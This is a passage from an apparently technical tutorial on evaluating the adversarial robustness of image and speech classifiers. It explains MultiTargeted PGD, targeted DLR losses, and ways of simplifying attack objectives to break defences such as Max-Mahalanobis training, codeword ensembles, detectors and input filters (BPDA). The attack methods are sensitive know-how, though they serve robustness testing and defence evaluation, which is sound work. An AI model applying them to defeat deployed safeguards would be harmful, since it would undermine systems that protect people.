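For the cat photograph, the dog objective starts at −1.0 and the frog objective at −3.0. Once either rises above zero, some class outranks cat and the label is wrong. For each image, the attack goes through these steps:

1. Pick a wrong class t.
2. Start at a random point of the allowed set.
3. Run PGD on L_t for a fixed number of steps.
4. Check the label after every step. Any wrong label is a success, even if it isn't t.
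5. If there was no success, go on to the next wrong class.

The image counts as robust only if every run fails. Splitting the attack doesn't have to increase the total number of runs. On a ten-class problem, MultiTargeted replaces 180 runs of ordinary PGD with 20 runs for each of the nine wrong classes.

### An example with three classes

Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a drawing of a linear classifier that has a single input value and three classes, of which class 0 is correct. These invented numbers match the drawing. The attacker may change the input by any δ from −1 to 1, and the objectives for the two wrong classes are

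$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.5 + 0.3\,\delta \qquad\qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.5 - 0.8\,\delta$$

| | δ = −1 | δ = 0 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective for class 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Objective for class 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Margin loss (the higher of the two) | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Class 1 never overtakes class 0, and class 2 overtakes it only near δ = −1, so the only errors are there. The margin loss is lowest at δ = 0 and rises on both sides. A run that starts below 0 moves to −1 and succeeds, while one that starts above 0 moves to 1 and stops there with the label still correct. With a random start, each run has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of two restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%.

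With the same two runs, MultiTargeted targets class 1 in one and class 2 in the other. The run for class 1 ends at δ = 1 and fails. The run for class 2 has no valley to get stuck in, so it reaches δ = −1 from any start, and the attack always succeeds.

In a more lopsided version of the drawing, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time, so a single run succeeds about 13% of the time. Class 2 is the leading wrong class only at the far end of the interval, and few random starts land there.

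To see how often this happens, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with one input value, drawing the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, compared with 100% for MultiTargeted. All of ordinary PGD's failures were in cases where only one wrong class was reachable, and it succeeded in 92.39% of those cases. When both wrong classes are reachable, ordinary PGD can't fail, because either both objectives rise in the same direction or there is an error at each end of the interval.

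With more classes, ordinary PGD again did worse when fewer of them were reachable. This is a problem for testers, because a good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach.

### The guarantee for linear models

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the input with the highest possible margin if the logits are linear functions of the input, the allowed set is convex, and the attack runs at least once per wrong class. A set is convex if the straight line between any two inputs in it never leaves the set. The usual set of images within epsilon of the original is convex.

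The proof rests on swapping the order of two maximums:

$$\max_{x' \in S}\; \max_{t \neq y}\,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y}\; \max_{x' \in S}\,(z_t - z_y)$$

The left side is the untargeted problem. Its inner maximum, taken over several linear functions, is convex, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that depends on where it started. On the right side, each run maximises one linear function over a convex set. Every local maximum is then a global one, so gradient ascent reaches the true maximum from any starting point. The largest of these maxima is the answer to the untargeted problem.

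If the threat model limits each pixel separately, a single step of size epsilon from the original image maximizes L_t for each class t. The gradient of L_t is the same everywhere, so its sign gives the direction each pixel should move.

The guarantee applies to the margin, and therefore to misclassification. Cross-entropy may be highest at a different input, because it also rises when several wrong classes gain at once.

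### Why the guarantee fails for deep networks

Swapping the maximums is valid for any network. With a deep network, though, each run is no longer guaranteed to reach its own maximum, because a single logit difference can have local maxima below the global one.

Gowal and colleagues describe this in terms of the set of all logit vectors that the network produces from allowed inputs. This set is convex for a linear network but can be non-convex for a deep one. They illustrate the effects of non-convexity with two counterexamples that use a linear classifier and a non-convex set of allowed inputs. In one, ordinary PGD with the margin loss reaches the worst-case input from a larger share of starting points than MultiTargeted does. In the other, which differs only by a slight shift of the original input, MultiTargeted reaches it from the larger share.

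Either result is possible because an objective for one class pushes the search in a fixed direction and stops where the edge of the allowed set blocks it. The margin loss changes direction when a different class has the highest score among the wrong classes. This change can move the search past a point where it would have stopped, or lead it to a point where it gets stuck without causing a misclassification.

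The guarantee holds again if the network is linear within the allowed set around a particular image. Adversarially trained networks are often close to linear in this sense. Gowal and colleagues compared the gradients of the logits at 100 random points around each of ten test images, since a perfectly linear network would have the same gradients at every point. Their CIFAR-10 networks were nearly linear by this measure, but their MNIST networks were not, except for a much smaller one.

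| MNIST network | PGD, 180 starts | MultiTargeted, 9 × 20 starts | MultiTargeted, 9 × 180 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

For the same amount of computation, MultiTargeted was stronger than the untargeted attack only on the small, more linear network. On the other two networks, it needed nine times as many starts to be equally strong. Three networks are a small sample, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction.

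### The 2019 leaderboards and the same models today

The attack became known through public leaderboards. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST Challenge*, released an adversarially trained digit classifier and ranked the attacks that other researchers submitted against it. There was a similar leaderboard for a CIFAR-10 model, and another for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues reported these results, with 1,000 steps per run:

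| Model | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | The two combined | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.42% |
| CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.51% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, epsilon 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.44% |

The MNIST leaderboard lists "MultiTargeted" at 88.36%, but that figure is for the combined attack, which adds runs on the margin loss. MultiTargeted alone was slightly weaker than the best earlier attack, and well-tuned ordinary PGD beat both versions. These differences are tiny, as each test set has 10,000 images and MultiTargeted caused 22 fewer misclassifications than PGD on MNIST, and 46 and 63 more on the two CIFAR-10 models. The comparison favored PGD, though, because Gowal and colleagues searched over settings for PGD and used one fixed setting for MultiTargeted.

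On the MNIST model, restarts matter more than the loss. In the leaderboard's baselines, 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy left 92.52% accuracy from a single start and 89.62% with 50 restarts, and switching to the margin loss made the attack slightly weaker in both cases. Choosing a target wasn't entirely new. An entry from May 2018 had already maximised the logit difference for "optimally chosen" targets, which reduced accuracy to 88.85%.

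Madry and colleagues closed the MNIST leaderboard to new entries in May 2022. MultiTargeted is now seventh on it. The best attack reduces the model's accuracy to 88.00%. Another attack ranked above MultiTargeted is ordinary PGD with a better way of choosing its starting points, which reduces accuracy to 88.13%.

The CIFAR-10 figures have barely changed. By April 2026, RobustBench listed robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 53.08% for the TRADES model and 44.04% for a model from the paper behind the other CIFAR-10 leaderboard. So MultiTargeted had already found nearly all the misclassifications that later attacks would find on these two models. Other models have since overtaken them. These two now rank 67th and 79th on RobustBench, where the leading model has 73.71%.

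On RobustBench, MultiTargeted adds little to AutoAttack, which already includes targeted runs. For eleven models, the lowest known accuracy comes from an evaluation that used both attacks. Adding MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or at most 13 images.

### What a failure on one target means

A targeted success is always an untargeted success, because a cat image that the classifier labels as a frog is misclassified. A targeted failure doesn't show that an untargeted attack would fail, because the attack might still succeed with another target, and ImageNet has 998 wrong classes besides frog. Results for a single target are therefore not comparable with untargeted robust accuracy.

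Two ImageNet networks by Xie and colleagues illustrate the difference. One was standard, and the other had extra blocks meant to remove noise from its internal features. Xie and colleagues attacked both with randomly chosen targets, and the denoising network looked stronger. It also looked stronger under ordinary untargeted PGD. When Gowal and colleagues attacked the leading wrong classes one by one, the two networks were about equally robust. They suggest that attacks can reach fewer wrong classes in the denoising network, which would help it against random targets and make ordinary PGD miss more errors. One reachable wrong class is enough for an error, so the denoising blocks had not improved untargeted robustness.

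Targeting every incorrect class takes a lot of computation. With 200 steps and 20 starts per class, which Gowal and colleagues used in several experiments, a ten-class problem needs up to 36,000 gradient evaluations per image. CIFAR-100 would need up to 396,000, and ImageNet nearly four million. Stopping at the first success avoids many of these evaluations on a weak model, but a robust image still has to go through every run.

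### Attacking only the top-scoring classes

To save computation, attackers usually rank the wrong classes by their logits on the original image and target only the few with the highest. Gowal and colleagues found that two targets per image were enough to clearly beat ordinary PGD on three of their four CIFAR-10 models, using the same amount of computation.

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured what this shortcut saves and misses. Its attack uses the same logit differences with Auto-PGD's adaptive step size. It targets the highest-scoring wrong class first and stops as soon as the attack on one class succeeds. The table compares attacks on the top three or five classes with attacks on all of them. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

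| Data set | Top 3: successes kept | Top 3: time | Top 5: successes kept | Top 5: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.13% | 33.58% | 99.78% | 55.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.49% | 3.11% | 99.82% | 5.07% |
| SVHN | 98.78% | 33.33% | 99.67% | 55.49% |

For CIFAR-100 this is an excellent bargain. The savings are less impressive for ten classes, where a full attack is affordable anyway.

The shortcut fails when the only reachable class has a low score on the original image. In the lopsided example above, class 1 is the highest-scoring wrong class at the original input, but only class 2 can overtake class 0. An attack that targets only class 1 would therefore fail no matter how many restarts it had.

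The risk grows with epsilon. Gao and colleagues compared three targets with nine on a CIFAR-10 network and found that using only three raised the measured robust accuracy by 0.03 points at an epsilon of 4/255, 0.42 points at 8/255 and 0.95 points at 12/255. A larger epsilon presumably lets the attack reach classes that started further down the ranking, so a shortlist that works at one epsilon may be too short at a larger one.

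Gao and colleagues also ranked the classes by the logits of the image after a 20-step PGD attack, instead of those of the original image. With three targets, this reduced the loss from 0.42 to 0.11 points on CIFAR-10, from 0.61 to 0.13 on SVHN and from 0.41 to 0.06 on CIFAR-100. They call the improvement limited and recommend the original ranking because it needs no extra computation. But ranking after PGD recovers about three quarters of the loss or more, and it usually adds little computation because a careful tester has usually run ordinary PGD already.

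### A targeted version of DLR

Croce and Hein use targeted runs in AutoAttack, with nine targets per image. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, and on ImageNet it covers fewer than one in a hundred. Their loss for a target t is

$$\mathrm{Targeted\text{-}DLR}(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

Ordinary DLR divides by the highest logit minus the third-highest. This would make the loss constant whenever the target was in third place, so Croce and Hein changed the denominator. Suppose the cat photograph has a fourth class, ship, with a logit of 0, and the target is frog. With the old denominator, the loss is (1 − 4)/(4 − 1), or −1. If the frog logit rises to 1.5, the loss is (1.5 − 4)/(4 − 1.5), which is still −1. The numerator and denominator change together, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. With the new denominator,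 the loss rises from −0.86 to −0.77. The new version needs at least four classes.

Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five restarts of the untargeted attack. The targeted version reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some of this advantage comes from having nearly twice as many runs, but that can't account for the largest differences.

| Model | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR |
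|---|---|---|
| Sensible adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.75% | 90.57% |

The first three are defences on which one half of the margin misleads the search, and splitting the attack by class lowers accuracy by about 12 points on each. On MNIST the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine models, but by at most 1.5 points, which fits the earlier finding that restarts matter more there. Targeted DLR was also the most reliable of AutoAttack's four components. On every model it was within 12 points of the best component, while Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

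But dividing the logit difference by anything may be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues ran 20-step PGD with the plain difference and with six rescaled versions of it on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The plain difference left 5,219 of the 10,000 test images misclassified, and targeted DLR left 5,078. The plain difference succeeded on 143 images where targeted DLR failed, and failed on only two where targeted DLR succeeded. With 100 adaptive steps and nine targets, the plain difference also matched AutoAttack's targeted version to within 0.1 points on all four networks they tested, in roughly a quarter of the time or less.

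Those networks were all trained with the same standard form of adversarial training. Scaling up a model's logits doesn't change DLR. This is an advantage on models with very large logits, but Gao and colleagues' comparison of the seven losses includes no such model. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, the plain difference is simpler and probably stronger. For an unfamiliar defence, targeted DLR is worth running as well, since the two attacks differ by a single line of code.

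## Shortening the objective for a defence with many parts

The losses described so far use the logits of a single network. Many defences have more parts between the photograph and the label, such as an ensemble of networks, a detector or a filter on the input. An attacker's first instinct is often to write an objective with a term for each part. Tramèr and colleagues did the opposite, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those that the defences' own designers had tried. Their case studies suggest this procedure:

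1. Write down the rule that decides the label when the finished system runs, including the rule for rejecting an input if there is a detector.
2. Measure which terms in that rule change the decision.
3. Optimise only those terms.
4. Test every resulting image on the complete, unmodified defence, and count only the images that succeed there.

The code is usually the best place to find the rule. Tramèr and colleagues often learned more from what the code did than from the theory behind it. For the second step, the tester can run some ordinary images through the defence and print each term. One defence scored each class by adding up four terms, but only one term varied much between classes, so the attack could ignore the other three.

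Because of the last step, dropping a term that mattered can't produce false successes. A tester who tries several short objectives should combine their results image by image, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. If one objective breaks 50 of 100 photographs and another breaks the other 50, the combined accuracy is 0%, even though accuracy under each objective alone is 50%.

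### Distances to class centres

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence known as Max-Mahalanobis, which trains a network to output a list of features, g(x), instead of logits. Each class has a fixed centre, μ_i, in feature space. Before training, an algorithm places the centres on a sphere, as far apart as possible. (With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle.) Training minimises the squared distance between each image's features and the centre of its class, so the features of cat photographs gather around the cat centre. Pang and colleagues argue that these dense clusters make the classifier more robust.

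Their paper contains a long theoretical argument for the design, but none of it appears in the rule that assigns a label:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_i \|g(x) - \mu_i\|$$

The label is the class with the nearest centre. A standard attack negates the distances to get logits, then applies softmax and cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. This fits the geometry if the distances are squared. With ten centres on a sphere of radius 10, the squared distance between any two centres is about 222, so features close to the cat centre are about that far from all the others. With such logits, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as it did with defensive distillation.

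The softmax plays no part in choosing the nearest centre, so the attack can leave it out. Tramèr and colleagues minimised the squared distance to a wrong class's centre directly:

$$L_t(x') = \|g(x') - \mu_t\|^2$$

They did this for each wrong class t in turn. The gradient of this loss with respect to the features is 2(g − μ_t), which is longest when the features are farthest from the target. The attack therefore gets its strongest signal at the start, where the softmax version gets almost none. On CIFAR-10, with epsilon at 0.031, they report these results:

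| Attack objective | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the softmax of the distances | 24% |
| The same, with the logits divided by a large constant | 18% |
| Squared distance to each wrong centre in turn | under 0.5% |

The new objective probably isn't the only reason for the result in the last row. Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation included no adaptive attack, but Pang and colleagues describe two. One used PGD to minimise the distance to a single target centre, the same formula as L_t, and left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The other maximised the distance from the true centre and left 24.8%. Pang and colleagues used several random restarts and found that increasing the steps to 100 or 200 made little difference.

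The clearest remaining difference is that Tramèr and colleagues targeted every wrong class. If an attack on one target fails on 26.6% of images, and failures on different targets are independent, attacks on all nine targets would fail on fewer than one image in 100,000. Real failures are not independent, because some images are harder to attack than others, but this rough figure suggests that the extra targets could account for most of the drop. Neither paper reports an experiment that separates the effect of the targets from that of the objective, and the search settings may have differed too.

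The attack that maximised the distance from the true centre can also reach a high objective value without causing a misclassification. Suppose the cat centre is at (10, 0), the dog centre at (−5, 8.7) and the frog centre at (−5, −8.7). Features at (30, 0) are 20 units from the cat centre, so the objective is high, but they are about 36 units from the other two centres, so the label is still cat. Minimising the distance to the dog centre has a milder version of this problem, since features can move closer to the dog centre and still be closer to the cat centre.

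The difference between the two squared distances has neither problem:

$$\|g - \mu_y\|^2 - \|g - \mu_t\|^2 = 2\,g \cdot (\mu_t - \mu_y)$$

This objective is positive exactly when the target centre is nearer than the true one. The right-hand side is simple because all the centres have the same length, so their squared lengths cancel. It is the plain logit difference from the previous section, written for a different kind of classifier. Pang and colleagues used it only in an attack that looked for the smallest Euclidean change, not in their PGD attacks. It is the natural objective to try first against a new defence of this kind.

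### An ensemble with a code book

Verma and Swami's defence from 2019 gives each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trains one network for each position in the string. If the codewords are 0110 for cat, 1010 for dog and 0001 for frog, the first network learns to output 1 for dogs and 0 for cats and frogs. The system compares all the outputs with the codewords and picks the class whose codeword is closest. Because each network learns a different task, Verma and Swami hoped that a change to the input that fooled one would not fool the others.

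The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% with epsilon at 0.031 and nearly 40% with epsilon at 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that the attack was broken. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same flat grey, and no classifier can then do better than 10% on ten equally common classes.

They found the likely cause in the code. It passed each network's raw score z through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, then took a logarithm and applied a softmax. The cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. At a raw score of 20, the sigmoid's slope is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and single precision rounds its output to exactly 1. Hardly any gradient passes back through these steps to the input.

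Tramèr and colleagues fixed the numerical problem by removing the sigmoid and the logarithm from the version they attacked, and they replaced cross-entropy with a margin-style loss. These two changes brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any of its 100 steps, which lowered accuracy to under 5%. The first two changes account for at least 37 points of the total fall, and the extra searching accounts for most of the rest. The results don't show how much of the 37 points came from each of the first two changes.

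Removing the sigmoid changes the objective slightly. Raising a raw score always raises the sigmoid's output, so the attack still pushes each network's score in the right direction. But raising a score from 5 to 50 barely changes the sigmoid's output, while it adds 45 to a total of raw scores. An attack on the raw scores can therefore keep working on a network that it has already fooled. Such a mismatch may weaken the attack very little. For example, an attack on a mixed-precision ensemble succeeded with a loss that ignored the ensemble's voting rule. The tester can check whether the attack still works by running the images through the original system.

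### Why sums of terms are hard to optimise

The objective is harder to simplify when a defence includes a detector, because the attack must both cause a wrong label and avoid rejection. The obvious objective is a classifier term plus a detector term weighted by λ. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found that the most obvious loss often made a defence look much more robust than it was.

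Part of the trouble is that the steepest term dominates the gradient of a sum. If the classifier term is a thousand times steeper than the detector term, the detector term has almost no effect on the search. The weight λ has the same problem as the constant c in Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack, because the slopes change as the search alters the image. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that in the worst case no single weight works for the whole search.

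Even a perfect optimiser can miss a successful attack when the objective is a weighted sum. Suppose the attacker can produce only three images, and an attack succeeds if the margin is positive and the detector's score is negative. The objective is the margin minus λ times the detector's score.

| | Margin | Detector score | Objective, λ = 0.5 | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
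| Image A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Image B | −2 | −3 | −0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Image C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Only image C succeeds. The detector catches A, and B still has the correct label. But A scores higher than C for every λ below about 1.27, and B scores higher than C for every λ above about 0.79. These ranges overlap, so no λ gives C the highest score. Bryniarski and colleagues call this kind of failure perturbation waste, because the attack uses up its allowed change on a requirement it has already met while the other remains unmet.

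One fix is to maximise the lower of the margin and the negated detector score. This objective is −2 for A, −2 for B and 0.2 for C. It is positive exactly when both requirements hold, and raising the higher of the two values no longer increases it.

Carlini and Wagner found another way to avoid the sum when they attacked a detector by Gong and colleagues, which was a separate network from the classifier. They combined the two networks into a single function with an extra class, "adversarial", which has the highest score exactly when the detector rejects the image. An ordinary targeted attack on this function meets both requirements, because the target class can't have the highest score if the detector rejects the image. They kept the function mostly linear so that its values would not vary by orders of magnitude during the search. The attack succeeded every time on MNIST, and the results on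 CIFAR-10 were very similar.

### Four terms replaced by a search along a line

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) built a detector on two properties of ordinary photographs. Random noise hardly changes the classifier's output, but a gradient attack can change the label in a few steps. Most adversarial examples lack one of these properties, because noise easily pushes an image back if it is only just across the decision boundary, and a further attack needs many steps to change the label if the image is deep inside the wrong class. The detector therefore measures the effect of noise and counts the steps an attack needs, and rejects any image that fails either check.

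To test the detector, they wrote an attack that minimises

$$L = \lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$$

The first term pushes the image into the wrong class, and the second keeps the output stable under noise. The third rewards images that a single gradient step can move into some other class, and the fourth does the same for a single step away from the predicted class. Only the first term had a weight, λ, which was set to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10 so that this term would dominate and nearly every image would get a wrong label.

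The table shows how often the detector caught their PGD attack on ImageNet with epsilon at 0.1. The learning rate sets the size of the attack's steps. Every column uses a threshold that wrongly rejects 20% of ordinary images.

| Learning rate | Noise check alone | Step count to a target class alone | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
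| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the learning rate rises, the attack gets better at passing the noise check and worse at passing the step-count check. Yu, Hu and colleagues also plotted the four terms during the attack. The noise term returned to its starting level after 50 steps, but the third term stayed high. They concluded that an attacker could not pass both checks.

The evidence did not justify that conclusion. Ordinary photographs pass both checks, so they are compatible in principle. The plot showed only that optimizing one sum, with one weight, had failed to produce an adversarial example that passed both.

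Tramèr and colleagues suspected as much and dropped the sum. They began with 100 steps of ordinary PGD, which gave an adversarial example x′ deep inside the wrong class. They then looked along the straight line between this image and the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1 - \alpha)x$$

At α = 1 the image is robust to noise but too far from the boundary. As α gets smaller, the image moves towards the boundary, and eventually noise changes its label. There is often a range of α in between where the image passes both checks. Every point on the line is within epsilon of the original because both ends are.

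Their first version tried 1,000 values of α. It was slow, because the detector runs an attack of its own on every image, and it sometimes missed a stretch that lay within a ten-thousandth of one end of the line. They replaced it with a binary search, which tests the midpoint of the remaining interval:

- If the image passes both checks, the attack has succeeded.
- If it passes only the noise check, it is too deep in the wrong class, so the search moves towards the original image.
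- If it passes only the step count, it is too close to the boundary, so the search moves towards x′.
- If it fails both, the attack generates a new x′ and starts again.

Fourteen halvings are enough to locate a point to within a ten-thousandth of the line's length. (Anyone implementing the search should work out the directions from this description, because the updates printed in the paper run the opposite way to its definition of α.)

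The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. The seemingly fundamental conflict therefore came from how the original attack searched. The number of terms does not explain all of the difference, because the original code also failed to normalise its gradients, which made its cross-entropy attack unusually weak. But the line search has no weights to tune, and the tester can work out what to do next from any of its four outcomes. With the four-term sum, a failure could have come from any term, from the weight or from the approximations of two of the gradients.

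### Keeping one gradient from undoing another

A line search needs a single quantity that trades one requirement against the other, and many detectors don't have one. Bryniarski and colleagues propose a more general method that still avoids the sum. At each step, the attack follows the classifier's gradient if the image doesn't have the target label, and the detector's gradient if it does. It therefore doesn't waste steps on fooling a classifier that is already wrong.

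Switching can make the search go round in circles, though. If the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step for the detector undoes the last step for the classifier. The remedy is to remove the part of the chosen gradient that affects the other requirement. For a chosen gradient a and another gradient b, both written as directions of improvement, the step is

$$a - \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\,b$$

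Suppose a is (2, 1) and b is (−1, 1). A small step along a helps the first requirement but hurts the second, because a · b is −1. The formula gives (1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to b. A small step in this direction leaves the second requirement unchanged and still helps the first, at a rate of 4.5 instead of 5.

Projection protects the other requirement only over short distances, since both gradients change as the image changes. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction leaves nothing. Taking the sign of the result, as PGD does when each pixel has its own limit, can also mean it is no longer perpendicular to the other gradient. Projection isn't always better in practice. On one of the detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked, with epsilon at 0.01, simple switching succeeded 83% of the time and projection 37%. They advise against using either method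 without first studying the defence.

Under the usual notation, the formula in their paper subtracts a multiple of the chosen gradient from that same gradient, which can't turn it away from the other gradient. The paper's text makes the intention clear, but *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a paper on training better detectors, repeats the formula unchanged.

### A sum that works

Some objectives with several terms are easy to optimise because the same solution is optimal for every term. Tramèr and colleagues found an example in speech recognition. The defence transcribes a whole recording, then transcribes the beginning separately, and rejects the recording if the second transcript differs too much from the beginning of the first. The two match for an ordinary recording but usually not for an adversarial one, because the attacker has tuned the changes to work on the whole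 recording.

An attack on this system needs one term for the whole recording and another for its beginning. The attacker chooses the target phrase for the whole recording, such as "open the door". For the beginning, the target could be the start of the system's current transcript of the whole recording, since the defence compares the two, but this can pull the beginning towards wrong text. Halfway through the search, for example, the full transcript may be "oall the moor". The second term would then pull the beginning towards "oall th" while the first term works to change that same text.

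Tramèr and colleagues avoided this conflict by using the chosen phrase as the target for both terms. If the beginning of the recording is currently transcribed as seven characters, its target is the first seven characters of "open the door". This target doesn't depend on the current transcript of the whole recording, and the finished recording can fully satisfy both terms. The terms are also the same kind of loss, so their scales are similar. One weight was enough, although Tramèr and colleagues had expected to need two.

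The defence can choose the length of the beginning at random, from 20% to 80% of the recording. The attack fooled the system at 25%, 50% and 75% at the same time, and this also worked for the lengths in between. It produced the chosen phrase and passed the detector every time. The largest change to the recording had a median size of 46 on a scale with 65,536 levels, about 12% more than the median of 41 for a system without the defence.

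The defence's designers had already tried an almost identical objective, but their attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the change. An attack with no limit should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the recording entirely. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in the implementation but couldn't check, because the designers had not released the attack's code. So the case is better evidence that a well-matched sum can work than that a badly chosen objective caused the original failure.

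### Parts that must stay in

An attack can often leave out a step after the network, because many such steps don't change the predicted class. A softmax, for example, never changes the order of the logits. This reasoning doesn't apply to steps before the network, because they change the image that the network receives.

Suppose a filter replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the loss is three times the first pixel minus the second. If each pixel can change by at most 8, an attack that ignores the filter raises the first pixel by 8 and lowers the second by 8. This would raise the loss by 32 without the filter, but the filter averages the two changes to zero, so the loss doesn't change. When the attack includes the filter, the loss is twice the average, so the attack raises both pixels by 8 and the loss rises by 16.

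The robust sparse Fourier defence used a filter of this kind. It compresses each image by keeping only the largest coefficients of a cosine transform, then rebuilds the image from them before classifying it. The defence was meant to resist attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount. The original evaluation made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then ran them through the filter, which removed their effect. The reported accuracy on MNIST was above 75% for attacks that changed up to 55 pixels. This was implausible because earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

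Tramèr and colleagues put the filter in front of the classifier and attacked the two together. Every operation in the filter already had a gradient, so the filter only had to be written in a library that computes gradients automatically. They then ran an existing attack by Carlini and Wagner without changing it. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for an undefended model, so the filter had added no measurable robustness.

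The objective must also keep any random step that comes before the network. Mixup inference blends the input with several randomly chosen images and averages the resulting logits. Its designers attacked it by averaging finished adversarial examples, and it still classified about 57% of the test images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every gradient step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defence.

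### Approximating a gradient without changing the objective

Some filters have no useful gradient, and a few designers chose them for that reason. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested filters such as JPEG compression, coarser colour values and rebuilding an image from small patches. They argued that the best of these were strong because they were random and had no gradient for an attacker to follow. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by attackers with partial knowledge of the system, but later adaptive attacks broke it.

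*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced one of the main tools for such attacks, the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). To compute a gradient, software runs the input forward through every step of the system, then works backwards and multiplies the slopes of the steps together. If one step has a slope of zero, the product is zero. BPDA keeps the real step in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth substitute in the backward pass. For a filter that changes an image only slightly, the substitute is usually the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1.

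Suppose a filter rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. A value of 140 becomes 128, as does every value between 112 and 144, so the filter's true slope in that range is zero. If a higher rounded value would increase the loss, BPDA still gives PGD an upward slope to follow. PGD moves the value to 142, 144 and then 146, where the filter's output jumps to 160 and the loss changes.

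The loss in this example is always the loss of the real defence, because the forward pass includes the real filter. BPDA changes only the direction of each step. Deleting the filter would change the objective, because the attacker would then be measuring the loss for values such as 142 that the network never receives. When an attack fails, a bad approximation may have stopped the search from reaching the maximum of a good objective. But if the objective rewards the wrong thing, improving the approximation won't fix it.

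BPDA works only if the substitute is close to the real step. Yu, Hu and colleagues used BPDA for the two terms in their objective that contain gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues cite this use as a warning and argue that a function must already be almost differentiable before BPDA can help.

The attack on ME-Net, another filter, shows how much the gradient estimate can matter against the same defence. ME-Net deletes pixels at random and fills in the gaps using matrix completion. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255. They first repeated the designers' attack, which used BPDA with the identity function. They then used expectation over transformation, averaging the gradient over 40 random sets of deleted pixels at each step.

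| Attack on ME-Net | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA with averaged gradients | 15% | 32% |

With adversarial training alone, the same kind of network keeps more than 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net weakened it. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the standard network with the filter removed and could not get its accuracy below 10%. This is only indirect evidence about the full defence, but it suggests that most of the remaining 15% accuracy comes from the network rather than the filter.

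They also found that the identity function approximated the filter poorly. The matrix-completion method barely filled in the gaps, so the output looked like the image with its pixels still missing. They therefore used the true gradient for deleting pixels and kept the approximation only for filling them in. This should have been more accurate, but the attack became slightly weaker.

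## Matching the features of another input

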